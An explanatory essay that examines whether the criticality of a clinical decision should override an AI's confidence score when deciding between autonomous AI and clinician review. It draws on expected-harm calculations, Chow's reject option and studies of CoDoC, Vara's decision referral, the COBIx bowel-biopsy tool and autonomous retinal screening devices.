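# Should the criticality of a clinical decision override an AI's confidence when choosing between autonomous AI and human review?

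## What are confidence and criticality, and what would an override be?

Biopsies of the large bowel make up about a tenth of the tissue samples that reach a pathology laboratory, and 30 to 40% of them turn out to be normal. Traditionally, a pathologist looks at every one. Artificial intelligence (AI) software can now read digital scans of biopsy slides. Suppose it classifies a slide as normal with 99% confidence. In practice, the hospital and the software's maker agree in advance on a rule for when a pathologist should also look, and that rule applies to thousands of cases.

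Most rules for choosing between autonomous AI and human review set a confidence cut-off, above which the AI acts alone and below which a clinician takes over. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (Jia, Evans and colleagues, 2025) holds that some decisions matter enough to need a clinician even when the AI is confident. Whether that is right depends a good deal on what "confidence", "criticality" and especially "override" mean.

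### Confidence and the two kinds of error

A confidence score is a number the AI attaches to an output to indicate how likely the output is to be right, whatever that output is. The AI is equally confident when it gives "normal" or "cancer" a score of 0.99, though the two outputs imply opposite things about the patient.

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy. A well-calibrated system is right 90% of the time on outputs it scores at 0.9, and half the time on those it scores at 0.5. Calibration is a property of many outputs taken together rather than of any single one. Among 10,000 biopsies scored at 0.99, a calibrated system gets about 100 wrong, and the scores don't show which ones.

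Calibration is also easier to achieve than it sounds. If 35% of a laboratory's bowel biopsies are normal, a program that labelled every slide "abnormal, 0.65" without examining it would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores would be useless for deciding which slides need human review. For that, scores must also tend to be higher on the slides the AI gets right than on those it gets wrong.

A false negative is a missed condition, such as a "normal" report on a slide with a small cancer in one corner. A false positive is a report of a condition that is not there, such as a "cancer" report on harmless inflammation. A missed cancer keeps growing untreated, while a false cancer report frightens the patient and leads to more tests, and perhaps an operation if nobody notices the error in time. A confidence score gives the probability of an error, but not how much harm it would do.

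### The three pathways

Deferral means passing a case from the AI to a clinician instead of letting the AI's output stand. Jia and colleagues set out three pathways for a case, and illustrate them with COBIx, an AI tool for colon and rectal biopsies:

- AI only, where the output is the final decision. COBIx classes a slide as normal with high confidence, the colon also looked normal through the endoscope, and the report goes out automatically.
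- Clinician only, where the AI makes no prediction. A transplant patient may have graft-versus-host disease, a complication too rare for COBIx to have learnt, so the slide goes straight to a pathologist.
- Clinician and AI together, where the clinician sees the AI's output and decides. COBIx finds a confident abnormality, and a pathologist reviews the slide with that finding to hand.

A rule that sends a case to "human review" therefore still has to specify whether the human sees the AI's answer.

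*From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) proposes five levels of clinical autonomy, from A0, where the software only supplies information, to A4, where it manages care and adapts as it goes. At A2, a person authorises each action before it takes effect. At A3, the AI acts within set bounds and nobody authorises the particular case, so the AI-only pathway begins there. The levels apply to a task and an action within a workflow rather than to the software as a whole, so one program could be at A3 for normal slides and at A1, where it only advises, for abnormal ones.

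### What criticality is, and what it is not

Criticality is how much a decision matters to the patient, judged by the harm that would follow if it were wrong. Jia and colleagues define it more loosely, as the "importance or significance of a decision in a given clinical context". The stricter, harm-based definition is useful because criticality is easily confused with urgency, how ill the patient is, and how difficult the case is.

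Urgency is how soon someone must decide. A routine eye check for a person with diabetes and no symptoms is critical but not urgent. It makes no difference whether the result arrives today or next week, but a wrong all-clear could eventually cause some loss of sight. Someone vomiting after an anaesthetic needs a drug now, but if two drugs would work about equally well, the choice between them is not very critical because picking the slightly worse one does little harm.

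COBIx shows how easily confidence and criticality can be confused. It sorts slides into normal and four abnormal categories: urgent and non-urgent neoplastic disease (tumours and their precursors), and urgent and non-urgent non-neoplastic disease. Jia and colleagues conclude from these categories that criticality is built into the tool. Urgency labels are sensible for ordering a pathologist's queue, but the normal category has no such label, and they rank a wrong "normal" as the most serious error. They handle that danger separately, by sending a confident "normal" to a pathologist whenever the endoscopy looked abnormal.

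Criticality is a property of the decision, and how ill the patient is can be a misleading guide to it. A patient in intensive care may be close to death, but staff still make dozens of decisions that hardly matter, such as whether to take a routine blood sample at six or at eight. A healthy thirty-year-old with a sore throat and a severe penicillin allergy could die from the wrong antibiotic.

Difficulty is also distinct from criticality. Two pathologists might struggle to agree on which of two minor changes a slide shows, even though neither change needs treatment. A trainee would spot a large, obvious cancer, but reporting it as normal would be disastrous. Difficulty is closer to confidence, because errors are likely in hard cases and a decent confidence score should drop on them. A designer who also adds difficulty to the criticality score counts it twice.

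Criticality also depends on what happens after the decision. A wrong "normal" does less harm if another test next month will correct it than if it ends the patient's follow-up. So the same output on the same slide can be more critical in one clinic than in another.

### Three things "override" could mean

A hard gate is a rule that sends every decision above a set level of criticality to a clinician, however confident the AI is.

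Under a sliding threshold, the AI needs more confidence to act alone as the decision becomes more critical. It might need a confidence of 0.90 for a trivial decision and 0.999 for one about a possible cancer.

The remaining possibility is to treat criticality as a weight in a calculation of expected harm, which is the chance of an error multiplied by the harm it would do. Let p be the chance that the AI's output is wrong, q the chance that the decision is still wrong after review, L the harm of an error and r the cost of a review. The expected total is pL if the AI acts alone and qL + r if a clinician reviews the case. The case goes to the option with the lower total.

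A hypothetical example shows how far these rules differ. Three biopsies are all highly critical, with L at 1,000 and r at 1, and their confidence scores are perfectly calibrated. The hard gate covers all three, and the sliding threshold at this criticality is 0.999.

| Biopsy | Confidence | p | q | Hard gate | Sliding threshold | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.004 | Review | Review | Review (5 against 10) |
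| B | 0.9995 | 0.0005 | 0 | Review | AI alone | AI alone (0.5 against 1) |
| C | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | Review | Review | AI alone (10 against 11) |

All three rules send biopsy A to a pathologist. On biopsy B, the AI is so rarely wrong that even a flawless reviewer would prevent too few errors to justify the review, and only the hard gate requires it. Biopsy C has the same criticality and AI confidence as A, but the pathologist would be wrong as often as the AI, so the calculation shows no benefit from review.

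Only the hard gate is an override in the ordinary sense. Under a sliding threshold, criticality raises the confidence an AI needs to act alone, but a sufficiently confident AI can still do so. In the expected-harm calculation, neither quantity overrides the other, and a third, the reviewer's own error rate, can determine the choice. The answer to the title question therefore depends on which rule is meant, and two people who agree that criticality should override confidence might still disagree about biopsy B. The York proposal can be read in more than one way. Its requirement for a clinician "even if the AI is confident" sounds like a hard gate, while its advice that designers consider criticality, confidence and the other factors together, with no hierarchy among them, sounds more like weighing.

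### Where AI already acts without case-by-case review

In April 2018 the US medical device regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), authorised IDx-DR, software that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the eye's blood vessels caused by diabetes. According to Retinal Physician's *FDA approves first AI device to detect diabetic retinopathy*, it was the first device on the US market to give a screening decision without a clinician also interpreting the image or the result. Jia and colleagues' statement that "No devices have been approved for autonomous use" was therefore about seven years out of date for the United States. IDx-DR either detects more than mild retinopathy and refers the patient to an eye specialist, or gives a negative result and advises rescreening in 12 months. If the photographs are too poor, it gives no result, and the patient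 needs a retest or a referral.

The York sentence is wrong in the loose sense of "approved" that the paper uses. The same paragraph calls purely supportive AI devices "approved", although most of them never went through the FDA's most demanding route to market, the only one the FDA calls "approval". The sentence is defensible only in the FDA's strict sense, because IDx-DR came through a different route, for new types of device with lower risk.

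It is more wrong now. The federal rule on retinal diagnostic software, eCFR's *Subpart B—Diagnostic Devices* as of August 2026, places these products in Class II, the middle of three risk classes, and requires a warning that they provide a screening diagnosis only. Other devices have followed IDx-DR under that rule. The American Academy of Ophthalmology describes EyeArt as the second autonomous system to win clearance. AEYE-DS came later, and the FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* record for another such device, iPredict-DR, shows that it was cleared on July 2, 2026.

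The FDA's decision summary, which Innolitics' *IDx-DR* page reproduces, reports how often the software erred in a trial that enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. Staff with no experience of eye imaging took the photographs after four hours of training. Of the 819 people with full results, 198 had more than mild retinopathy, and the software missed 25 of them. It also flagged about 65 of the 621 people who did not have it.

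A person with a false positive sees an eye specialist, who can correct the mistake, but a person with a false negative is advised to return in a year, and no eye specialist looks at the photographs. The FDA tells physicians to review the results and advise patients on referral, but nobody has to re-read the images. In the terms above, negative results take the AI-only pathway, while positive results lead to a clinician.

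The figures for AEYE-DS are close to those in the opening biopsy example. In two studies that the FDA (2024) relied on when it cleared the device for a handheld camera, about 99% of negative results were right, so roughly one patient in a hundred with an all-clear had the disease. The FDA let those results stand without a second reader. Criticality is a plausible reason, because retinopathy usually progresses slowly, the next screening gives another chance to find it, and the device caught every participant with a more advanced grade of retinopathy. If a 99% confident "normal" misses a bowel cancer, there may be no such second chance. For these eye devices, the maker and the regulator judged the whole task once, in advance, rather than having the device sort each patient by confidence and criticality.

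Autonomous AI has since moved into decisions where a miss is more serious. *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI* (Constantin, September 2026) reports that the Berlin company Vara obtained European Union clearance for an AI that reports clearly normal mammograms with no radiologist reading them. Most European screening programmes have two readers for every mammogram. Vara estimates that about 97% of the examinations are normal, according to Pixel Magazine's *IA alemã recebe primeira aprovação CE para dispensar radiologista* (2026), and any that the AI does not find clearly normal still go to at least one radiologist. Outside imaging, Utah has let an AI renew some prescriptions. In Britain, Health Education England's *Factors affecting confidence in AI during CRDM* classes any triage tool that leaves patients without review by a human clinician as high-risk, which would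 include a tool that only issues all-clears.

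## Why send a confident AI output to a clinician?

Jia and colleagues were responding to earlier designs that let an AI decide the cases it was most confident about. The two most important came from Google researchers, who worked on breast cancer and tuberculosis, and from Vara, a Berlin mammography company. In simulations, both designs outperformed clinicians working alone. So anyone who wants clinicians to review confident outputs too has to explain what that extra review is for.

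### CoDoC: comparing the AI with clinicians at each score

CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow) is a small program that works alongside an existing diagnostic AI and chooses, for each patient, between the AI's answer and the clinicians'. For each of a few hundred or more past cases, it needs the AI's score, the clinician's reading of the image, and whether the patient had the disease (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023, *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*). The score runs from 0 (certainly no disease) to 1 (certainly disease), so the AI is confident at both ends and unsure in the middle.

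CoDoC uses the past cases to estimate how often the AI and the clinicians are right at each score. Suppose radiologists did better than the AI on mammograms scored between 0.2 and 0.6, and worse on the rest. CoDoC would send new mammograms in that band to a radiologist, who reads them without the AI's output, and use the AI's answer for the others. Cancers are rare in screening, so a few unusual cases can shift the edges of the band a long way. CoDoC therefore smooths its estimates across neighbouring scores. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) found in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* that smoothing worked better than simply searching for the best cut-offs when there were few past cases, but made almost no difference when there were many.

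Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition who test positive for it, and specificity is the share of people without the condition who test negative.

The main test used mammograms from 25,856 women screened at two English centres, 414 of whom had a confirmed cancer within 39 months. Compared with the usual two readers, plus a third opinion where needed, CoDoC gave 25% fewer false positives at the same false-negative rate and cut clinicians' workload by 66%, from 2.1 readings per woman to 0.7. The 25% looks slightly high, because specificity rose from 96.1% to 96.9%, which means about a fifth fewer false positives. With a different AI and data from a New York hospital, specificity rose by 6.5 percentage points and human readings fell by 53%, but that test set contained only about 30 cancers, too few to show much about how often cancers were missed.

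The results were more mixed for tuberculosis, where the AI reads a chest X-ray to help decide who should have a sputum test. Dvijotham and colleagues tried CoDoC with five commercial tools on records from 23,954 people at three centres in Dhaka, Bangladesh. False positives fell by 5–15% with three of the tools, but CoDoC brought no real gain with the other two. To find out whether a better rule could have helped, the team gave CoDoC an unfair advantage by letting it learn from the test answers and defer up to ten separate bands of scores, but the results hardly improved. These two tools were so much better than the radiologists that the team couldn't use their scores to pick out a useful group of cases for a radiologist to take over.

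### Decision referral: two cut-offs and a safety net

Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, call Vara's design "decision referral". The AI reports a mammogram as normal if its score is below a lower cut-off. All other mammograms go to a radiologist, who doesn't see the AI's output at first. If the radiologist then reads a mammogram as normal but its score was above an upper cut-off, a warning appears.

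They tested it on records from the German screening programme, against a single radiologist working without AI. On 82,851 examinations from two sites not used in training, sensitivity rose by 2.6 percentage points, to 89.8%, and specificity by 1.0 point, to 94.3%. The AI alone correctly cleared 63% of examinations. When the same AI had to read every mammogram, it did worse than the radiologists on both measures, so the gain came from choosing the right cases for it.

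A programme can move the two cut-offs to suit its priorities. One pair automated 73.8% of examinations and left sensitivity about the same. A more cautious pair automated 44.5% and raised sensitivity by 4.6 points, with slightly more false positives. The data included only cancers that screening had found, so all these figures leave out any cancer that the AI and both original readers would have missed. The simulation also assumed that radiologists would accept every AI suggestion, right or wrong. Vara paid for the study.

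Both papers are now dated. Dvijotham and Cemgil called CoDoC "purely theoretical" research on old records, though they released the code. AI for mammography has since moved into live use. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025) studied AI in a working programme, and Vara's clearance in September 2026 covers the most contentious part of decision referral, giving the all-clear without a radiologist.

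### The York argument, premise by premise

Jia and colleagues object that CoDoC "overlooks the fact that not all decisions carry the same criticality". They never set their argument out in steps, but it seems to run like this:

1. Decisions differ in criticality.
2. A confidence score does not measure consequences.
3. A clinician's review adds protection.
4. So some confident outputs still need a clinician.

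Clinical decisions differ in criticality. Jia and colleagues give the example of the large bowel, where abnormalities range from minor changes that need no treatment to cancer. But criticality is hard to use for routing cases, because the harm of a wrong output depends on the truth that the AI has missed, which nobody knows when the output appears. A wrong "normal" might mean a missed harmless polyp or a missed cancer. At most, a designer can estimate the average harm across everything a wrong "normal" could have missed, perhaps separately for different groups of patients. These averages differ, but they distinguish cases much less precisely than the phrase "a critical decision" suggests. Estimating them requires both evidence about what happens to patients after each kind of error and a value judgement about how bad each outcome is.

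By definition, a confidence score doesn't measure consequences, but a routing rule can still account for them, as a sliding threshold does. The point is therefore an argument against using one cut-off for everything, not against routing by confidence in general. Jia and colleagues also warn that neural networks tend to be overconfident, but that is a separate problem, which better calibration would fix.

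The argument for review depends largely on whether a clinician adds protection, and Jia and colleagues themselves give several reasons to doubt it. They say there is little evidence that keeping a clinician in charge of every AI output improves performance, that it might even lower sensitivity, and that seeing the AI's answer can anchor a clinician to it. Yet for the most critical decisions they recommend the same arrangement, a clinician and the AI together. They propose improvements, such as showing the clinician the AI's reasons and limiting how often this double-check happens. These may well help, but Jia and colleagues don't test them in the paper.

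Evidence from the earlier designs also challenges the case for sending confident outputs to a clinician. Vara's AI was more accurate than the radiologists on the mammograms where it was most confident, which are the cases in dispute. All five tuberculosis tools outperformed the radiologists in Dhaka. Outside imaging, Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) lists reports of language models beating physicians at diagnosis and at recommending treatment. If the clinician performs worse than the AI, why would a clinician's opinion make a confident output safer?

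One reason is that a clinician who misses more disease than the AI can still be valuable as a second reader. Suppose the AI misses 1 in 100 diseased slides and a pathologist misses 3 in 100. Replacing the AI with the pathologist would triple the misses. But if the pathologist checks the slides that the AI has called normal, a diseased slide is missed only when both of them miss it. If their errors are unrelated, that happens to 3 diseased slides in 10,000.

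In practice, the AI's errors and the pathologist's will be related. Some slides are hard for everyone, and Jia and colleagues concede that their tool may struggle with the same ones as pathologists. A pathologist who has just read "normal, 0.99" may also look less carefully. The true figure for the double-check therefore lies somewhere between 3 in 10,000 and 1 in 100. Neither CoDoC nor decision referral tested it, because in both, clinicians read the deferred cases without seeing the AI's output first, and nobody rechecked the AI's confident all-clears.

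A clinician can also notice things outside the AI's task. As Dvijotham and colleagues acknowledge, a radiologist who reads a chest X-ray for tuberculosis may spot another disease. A study that compares the AI and the radiologist only on tuberculosis leaves this out, so it probably understates what the radiologist contributes.

Even if having a clinician review critical outputs would prevent some serious harm, it doesn't follow that those outputs need review. A pathologist who rechecks a thousand slides that the AI confidently classified as normal has less time for the slides that contain disease. The argument also needs the premise that the harm prevented is worth the time, and Jia and colleagues offer no figures for that. However, they claim only that some decisions require a human even when the AI is confident, and a single convincing example would be enough to prove it.

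### Does CoDoC ignore criticality?

Not altogether. Its users choose a number, λ, between 0 and 1, and CoDoC looks for the deferral rule that maximises

λ × sensitivity + (1 − λ) × specificity.

Raising λ gives missed disease more weight relative to false positives. Even equal weighting (λ = 0.5) strongly favours catching cancer, because cancers are rare. In the UK test set, catching one more cancer raises sensitivity by 1/414, while clearing one more healthy woman raises specificity by only 1/25,442. A missed cancer therefore counts as much as about 61 false positives at λ = 0.5 and about 246 at λ = 0.8.

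With deferral to one reader, CoDoC reached a sensitivity of 72.6% and a specificity of 91.8% at one setting, and 64.4% and 96.5% at another. Among the women in the test set, the first setting would catch about 34 more cancers than the second but produce about 1,200 more false positives. Choosing between them requires a judgement about how much a missed cancer matters.

CoDoC also takes account of the reviewer, by comparing the AI's accuracy with the clinicians' at each score. It would defer to clinicians even at 0.01 or 0.99 if they did better there. Jia and colleagues leave out this comparison when they describe CoDoC as relying on the AI when the AI is confident and on humans when it isn't. CoDoC can also include a penalty for each deferral. In terms of the expected-harm calculation, it has p, q, r and two values of L, one for a miss and one for a false positive.

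CoDoC has no value of L for the individual patient. Two women's mammograms might both score 0.03, although one woman will be screened again in three years and the other has just had her last invitation. A missed cancer would probably harm the second woman more, but CoDoC treats them identically because it uses only the score. It also doesn't distinguish a slow-growing cancer from an aggressive one, because the past cases record only whether there was a cancer. CoDoC did defer more often for women over 70, without any information about their age, but it did so because the AI was less accurate for them, not because a miss would do them more harm.

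The fix seems fairly simple. A screening programme could set a higher λ for women at their last screening, and it wouldn't need new data if the AI and the readers are as accurate for these women as for the rest. Jia and colleagues are right that CoDoC as published can't adjust to the criticality of a particular case, but a designer could fix this without giving up on learned deferral.

They also make the AI-only decisions in CoDoC sound more final than they are. As with the eye-screening devices, a positive result only leads to further tests (a recall in breast screening or a sputum test for tuberculosis), but nobody checks a false negative.

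### COBIx, step by step

Jia and colleagues work through only one example, the bowel-biopsy tool COBIx. A pathologist reads the slide in the usual way if the image is out of focus, shows too little tissue, or comes from the wrong part of the gut or from a transplant patient. For the remaining slides, the software picks out structures such as glands and cell nuclei, and a neural network uses them to assign one of the five classes.

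The trial protocol, University Hospitals Coventry and Warwickshire NHS Trust's *COBIx* (2025), defines the classes. "Neoplastic urgent" includes cancers, lymphomas and high-grade dysplasia (precancerous tissue). "Non-neoplastic urgent" includes acute inflammation, ulcers and dead tissue. Two non-urgent classes cover the remaining abnormalities, and "normal" can include subtle irregularities that don't matter to the patient.

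The cut-offs are deliberately strict for the most dangerous features. Even a small area of cancer or high-grade dysplasia is enough to classify the whole slide as abnormal, and a pathologist must then look at it. The classification therefore reflects some of the criticality before anyone considers the AI's confidence.

The next step depends on the class, the confidence score and the endoscopy. The table compares COBIx with the two earlier designs, using the usual pattern for CoDoC.

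| Design | Confident "normal" | Confident "abnormal" | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoDoC | AI only | AI only | Clinician only |
| Decision referral | AI only | Radiologist, with a warning if they report it as normal | Radiologist only |
| COBIx | AI only if the endoscopy was normal, otherwise a pathologist | Pathologist, who sees the AI's finding | Pathologist, who can ask for the AI's output |

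COBIx is much closer to decision referral than to CoDoC. It mainly adds the endoscopy check, the transplant exception and a step that shows abnormal findings to the pathologist early. Jia and colleagues argue that a scheme for reporting chest X-rays the AI is confident are normal wastes its ability to find lesions that humans miss.

In COBIx, a wrong "normal" is the error that Jia and colleagues fear most, yet "normal" is the only output that can be released without human review. A hard gate would send every "normal" to a pathologist, leaving COBIx nothing to automate. So whatever Jia and colleagues mean by their argument, their own example relies on the most harmful error being rare rather than applying a hard gate to it.

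The endoscopy check keeps wrong "normal" outputs rare, and a made-up example shows how much difference it could make. Suppose COBIx calls 2% of abnormal slides normal and correctly clears 90% of normal ones. If 10% of slides are abnormal among patients whose colon looked normal, about 1 in 400 of COBIx's "normal" outputs for those patients would be wrong. If 90% of slides are abnormal among patients whose colon looked abnormal, 1 in 6 would be wrong.

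Jia and colleagues say that this check reflects criticality because it targets false negatives. That is partly true, but most of the case for review in the example comes from p, the chance of an error, which rises nearly seventyfold. An AI that took the endoscopy report into account would be less confident about those slides. COBIx's best safeguard is therefore mainly a correction to an incomplete confidence score, and someone who thought that criticality should never override confidence could still adopt it.

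The transplant exception is also about the chance of an error, and it works only if someone has recorded the transplant. Newer models may weaken the case for some exceptions of this kind. *Artificial intelligence (AI) capable of identifying uncommon gastrointestinal pathologies* (Xi, 2026) describes a study by Dippel and colleagues in which the best model detected unfamiliar cancers with high accuracy but missed some subtle changes in tissue. This suggests that rarity alone is a poor reason to bypass the AI. An exception is easier to justify for conditions such as spirochetosis, an infection that barely alters the tissue and that Jia and colleagues mention as a possible blind spot.

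### How strong is the proposal, and has anyone tested it?

Under Jia and colleagues' delegation criteria, the rules for choosing a pathway, designers first consider whether the task is suitable. Jia and colleagues think pathology and radiology are better candidates than intensive care, where patients' conditions change quickly. Designers then consider five factors: clinical context, criticality, the confidence score, the known failure modes of the AI, and those of humans. None of the five outranks the others, so the proposal is weaker than a rule that criticality always overrides confidence.

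The wording varies elsewhere, however. One passage says that involving a human "would be necessary" for outputs of greater significance, while another says that the most critical decisions should "ideally" combine the AI and a clinician. COBIx suggests a reading that fits most of this, in which any one factor can veto the AI-only pathway and the factors aren't weighed against each other. A slide takes that pathway only if it passes every test, so a "normal" result that contradicts the endoscopy goes to a pathologist even with a score of 0.9999. This rule is easy to explain to a hospital, but it doesn't specify how strict each veto should be.

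Three of the eight people who wrote the COBIx paper have ties to Histofy, which University of Warwick's *COBIx* names as the owner of the algorithm. Simon Graham and David Snead co-founded the company and own shares in it, and Harriet Evans does occasional work for it. The paper's declaration of interests lists these ties but not the ownership of the algorithm. The conflict matters more for the claim that slides the AI confidently calls normal are safe to release than for the claim that abnormal slides need a pathologist, since the latter limits what the product can do alone.

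Jia and colleagues posted the proposal in March 2025 and seem never to have published it in a journal. The White Rose university repository still lists it as a preprint.

COBIx itself has been through a much larger study, with Snead as chief investigator, mainly to compare its classifications with pathologists' at NHS hospitals in England and Scotland. The protocol requires a sensitivity of at least 95% and at least 90% of "normal" outputs to be right, so COBIx could pass with one "normal" in ten wrong. This wouldn't be the error rate in an ordinary laboratory, because the sample includes extra cases of rare disease and the investigators plan to use endoscopy findings to reduce false negatives. But the 90% requirement is still well below the 99% in the opening example.

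The pass mark also counts every missed abnormality equally, whether it is cancer or mild inflammation. The protocol measures agreement on urgent and non-urgent disease only as a tertiary outcome, and only for slides that both COBIx and the pathologist classified as abnormal, so it would exclude an urgent cancer that COBIx classified as normal. Because the proposal depends on some errors being far worse than others, the most useful figure would be the number of cancers among slides that COBIx confidently classified as normal from patients with a normal endoscopy.

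That figure doesn't seem to be public yet. The trial registry entry, ISRCTN's *COBIx* (2024), lists the study as completed with 10,594 cases enrolled, but had no results when it was last edited on June 17, 2026. The protocol scheduled the clinical results for the end of that month, but none seem to have appeared.

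## What does expected harm say about an override?

Simple algebra shows when a clinician's review is worthwhile, and how that changes as a decision becomes more critical, even without figures for the harm that review prevents. Higher stakes usually strengthen the case for review, but they can also weaken it.

### Chow's reject option

In 1970 C. K. Chow worked out when a pattern-recognition program should decline to answer. Declining carries a fixed loss, such as the time of the person who then does the job, and the program should decline whenever the expected loss from its best answer exceeds this fixed loss. Chow treated all errors as equally bad. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2023) recounts how others later extended the rule to cases where some errors are worse than others.

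Under Chow's rule, the AI defers to human review when pL is greater than r, where p is the probability of an error, L is the harm the error would cause, and r is the burden of a review. The AI may therefore act alone up to p = r/L. If r is 20 and L is 1,000, that limit is 0.02. If L is 100,000, the limit drops to 0.0002, so the AI must be at least 99.98% confident to act alone.

A sliding threshold follows from Chow's rule. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive the same threshold for language models that must either act or ask a person. If a wrong action is four times as harmful as asking, the model should ask whenever its confidence is below 75%. On their own, the eight models they tested switched from asking to acting at confidence levels ranging from about 53% to over 90%, so a hospital would be unwise to let the model set its own threshold.

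Chow's rule doesn't account for the reviewer's mistakes. It gives declining a fixed penalty r, as if whoever takes over were always right. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju keep that assumption, and Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, treat human evaluations as the truth. With a perfect reviewer, the highest error rate the rule allows falls towards zero as L grows, so a critical enough decision goes to a clinician unless the AI is certain. This is very nearly a hard gate, and much of a hard gate's appeal probably comes from imagining a reviewer who makes no mistakes.

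In a more realistic precedent from medicine, Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer proposed that a doctor should treat once the probability of disease is high enough that the expected benefit outweighs the expected harm. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* explains that they then allowed for a further test that is sometimes wrong. Such a test is worth doing only in a middle band of probabilities, where its result could change the decision. A clinician's review is likewise an imperfect test of the AI's output.

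### A reviewer who can be wrong

The expected-harm calculation allows for a fallible reviewer by comparing pL for the AI alone with qL + r for a reviewed case. Review is better when

pL > qL + r.

Subtracting qL from both sides and dividing by L gives

p − q > r/L.

The left side, the reduction in the chance of an error, must exceed the cost of a review relative to the harm of an error. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) proves the same condition for software that reads invoices and bank statements. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) had already proved an equivalent condition for small models that can pass a case to a larger one.

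The AI may therefore act alone if p is at most q + r/L. The table shows this limit when reviewed decisions are wrong 1% of the time (q = 0.01) and the burden of a review is 20 (r = 20).

| Harm of an error (L) | Highest p for AI alone | Expected harm at p = 0.02 | Expected harm at p = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.03 | AI alone 20, review 30 | AI alone 5, review 30 |
| 10,000 | 0.012 | AI alone 200, review 120 | AI alone 50, review 120 |
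| 100,000 | 0.0102 | AI alone 2,000, review 1,020 | AI alone 500, review 1,020 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01002 | AI alone 20,000, review 10,020 | AI alone 5,000, review 10,020 |

An output with p = 0.02 should switch from autonomous AI to human review at L = 2,000. Below that threshold, the burden of review outweighs the harm it is expected to prevent. Jia and colleagues have in mind cases above the threshold, where the AI is 98% confident but the stakes still justify a second opinion.

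An output with p = 0.005 never changes pathway, because review would double its chance of being wrong. Review would raise expected harm by 25 at L = 1,000 and by 520 at L = 100,000. When the AI is more reliable than the reviewed decision, higher stakes strengthen the case for using its output without review.

As L grows, r/L approaches zero and the limit approaches q. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) arrives at the same limit by leaving out the cost of review, so the model keeps a case whenever it is at least as accurate as the best available expert. Most of the change in the table occurs at lower values of L. Between L = 100,000 and L = 1,000,000, the confidence required rises by less than 0.02 percentage points. Above a certain level of criticality, scoring it more finely therefore makes little difference to a hospital, and a better estimate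 of q would be much more useful.

In *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) tested how a reviewer's accuracy affects overall accuracy, using software that predicts whether the Columbia River is warm enough to harm salmon. Review raises accuracy only if the reviewer is more accurate than the software on the cases sent for review, where the software was right about 93% of the time. Simulated reviewers who were right 90% of the time lowered overall accuracy from 92.7% to 91.3%, while those who were right 95% of the time raised it to 93.6%.

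Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction*, ran a similar exercise on 15 datasets, including mammography and hospital readmissions. As they raised the penalty for a miss from 5 to 50, the highest penalty per review at which review was still worthwhile rose from 0.82 to 4.35. Under their standard settings, the benefit held only if reviewers were wrong less than 18% of the time.

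### Misses and false alarms

So far, every error has carried the same harm, L, whether the AI or the clinician made it. That is reasonable for a drug dose that could be dangerously high or dangerously low, but much less so for an all-clear.

A clinician who rechecks slides the AI called normal can't add a missed cancer, because the AI has already missed any cancer among them. The recheck can only catch those cancers or add false positives.

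For the earlier output with p = 0.005, suppose that L = 100,000, that the clinician catches half the misses but wrongly flags 1% of the healthy patients, and that each false alarm does harm of 100. The expected harm is 500 without review and 271 with it, made up of 250 from the remaining misses, about 1 from false alarms and 20 for the clinician's time. Review makes wrong decisions more than twice as common (about 1.2% against 0.5%) but cuts the expected harm by almost half. If the harm of a miss keeps growing while the harm of a false alarm stays fixed, the error rate at which the AI may act alone falls towards zero after all, provided that the clinician catches at least some misses.

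This is a better argument for human review of critical all-clears than any in the York paper, but it reverses for positive findings. A clinician who rechecks a correct "cancer" report might dismiss it, so the worse a miss is, the more dangerous it is to let one clinician overrule the AI. COBIx releases some "normal" slides and has a pathologist review the abnormal ones, which is the opposite of what this calculation alone would suggest. There are other reasons to review abnormal slides, such as the risk that a false cancer report leads to an operation.

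The river study shows the same pattern. Yu and colleagues set the penalty for a false alarm at 3 and for a review at 1, and raised the penalty for a missed warm day from 1 to 500. The share of days sent for review rose from 1.7% to 44% and then leveled off. About 45% of the test days were not warm, so by then the rule was probably sending nearly every "not warm" prediction to a reviewer, which is in effect a hard gate for that type of output.

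When a missed day counted as 100 units of harm, acting automatically caused about 2.6 units a day. Adding reviewers who were right only 70% of the time reduced that to about 1.6, even though overall accuracy fell to 84%. When Yu and colleagues instead had the software raise the alarm more readily, with no reviewer, harm fell to 0.6, almost the same as their method achieved with a perfect reviewer. A designer who worries about missed cancers should therefore ask first whether the AI is too quick to call a slide normal. In screening, human review and readier alarms overlap, because a positive result already leads to a clinician.

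### If nobody knows the AI's error rate

A hard gate ignores p above some level of criticality. One good reason to ignore p would be that its true value is unknown, since a confidence score is only an estimate. *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction* (2025) points out that the standard reject rule assumes the true probabilities are known. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that expected cost rises with any systematic bias in the estimate, and an overconfident model acts alone too often.

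Very low error rates are also hard to demonstrate. Lonkar calculates that a system would need about 2,995 independent, error-free cases to show, at the usual 95% level, that its error rate is below 1 in 1,000. Slides from one scanner or laboratory may share the same problems, so 3,000 of them could provide much less evidence than 3,000 independent cases. The amount of evidence needed also depends on the reviewer. At L = 100,000 and r = 20, an AI's error rate must be below 0.0002 for its expected harm to be lower than that of review by a perfect reviewer, and showing this takes about 15,000 error-free cases. If reviewed decisions are wrong 1% of the time, about 300 are enough.

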